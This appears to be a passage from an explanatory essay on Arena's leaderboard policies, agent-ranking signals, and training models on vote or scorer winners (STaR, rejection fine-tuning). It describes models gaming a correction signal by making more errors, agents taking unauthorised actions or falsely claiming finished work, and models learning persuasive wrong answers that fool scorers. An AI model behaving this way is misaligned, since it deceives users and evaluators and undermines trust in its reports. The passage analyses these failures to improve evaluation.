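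Arena has adopted some of the recommendations. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, since September 2025 it has marked a model's score as "preliminary" if the votes came from anonymous testing, until enough new votes arrive after release. It also began discarding votes from people with anomalous voting patterns. In May 2026, it corrected a new set of votes for two biases, one towards the answer on the left and one towards models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier part of the conversation.

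But companies can still test several private variants. Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score and suggested a limit of three variants at a time. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, sets no fixed limit. Under it, Arena privately sends the makers of unreleased models their results, along with conversation data to help improve the models. A company that wants a score listed before a model's public release must now confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical.

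Since June 2026, Arena has also ranked agents without asking users to compare two answers. It started with five signals. Three came from users: whether they approved the result, praised it more than they complained, and accepted the agent's corrections. The other two were errors that software can detect: failed commands and calls to tools that don't exist.

These signals can also reward the wrong thing. Until September 2026, the correction signal gave a model credit for fixing a mistake after a user complained, but none for avoiding the mistake, so a model that made more errors had more chances to earn credit. Arena now scores every turn it can judge. In October, it added an Alignment Index that tracks unauthorised actions, false attribution and agents' false claims to have finished work. The index counts some kinds of deception against a model, but the main text leaderboard still ranks models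 by people's votes, whether or not the preferred answer is correct.

### When winning means being right

Training on winners can also make a model more accurate. STaR, a method that Eric Zelikman and colleagues introduced in 2022 for questions with known answers, trains a model on its own reasoning when that reasoning leads to the right answer. It improved accuracy on arithmetic and common-sense questions. El and Zou's rejection fine-tuning is a form of STaR that differs from the original mainly in how the winner is chosen.

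We can use the formula from the start of this section to see how much this matters, with x now the share of correct answers and q the chance that a correct answer beats a wrong one. Suppose a model starts with a 60% chance of answering each question correctly.

| How often the correct answer wins | After 1 round | After 3 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (exact check) | 84% | 99.9% | nearly 100% |
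| 55% | 62% | 67% | 81% |
| 50% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 45% | 58% | 53% | 36% |

A scorer that is right only slightly more often than chance still improves the model, and one that is slightly worse than chance gradually ruins it. Real models improve less than the first row suggests, because on some questions they never produce a correct answer to learn from. An exact check of the final answer can also reinforce faulty reasoning that happened to reach the right answer.

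How the scorer chooses between a right answer and a wrong one is therefore important. El and Zou's audience saw only the two messages, so when a pitch said that a watch case was made of silicone, nobody in the audience could look at the original description, which didn't mention silicone. ChatGPT's users are in a similar position when they rate an answer to a question they can't answer themselves. A checker with access to the facts can favour the true claim, as long as it checks the claims that matter.

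A scorer that picks the correct answer 55% of the time early in training may also drop below 50% as the model learns to write more convincing wrong answers. The model's accuracy would then rise for a while before falling, as it can in best-of-n when n grows. Developers can watch for this by regularly testing the model on held-out questions with known answers.

None of these studies observed a router's weights and its models' training changing together. El and Zou changed the models but had no router, and OpenAI's account concerns one model. Arena comes closest, with a router called Max that it built from more than 5 million votes and periodically updates to include new models. The makers of those models receive data from the same site. But Arena's published results compare Max with the models available at one point in time, so they can't show whether the makers trained their models to suit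 the votes that Max learned from, or whether Max then sent those models more queries.
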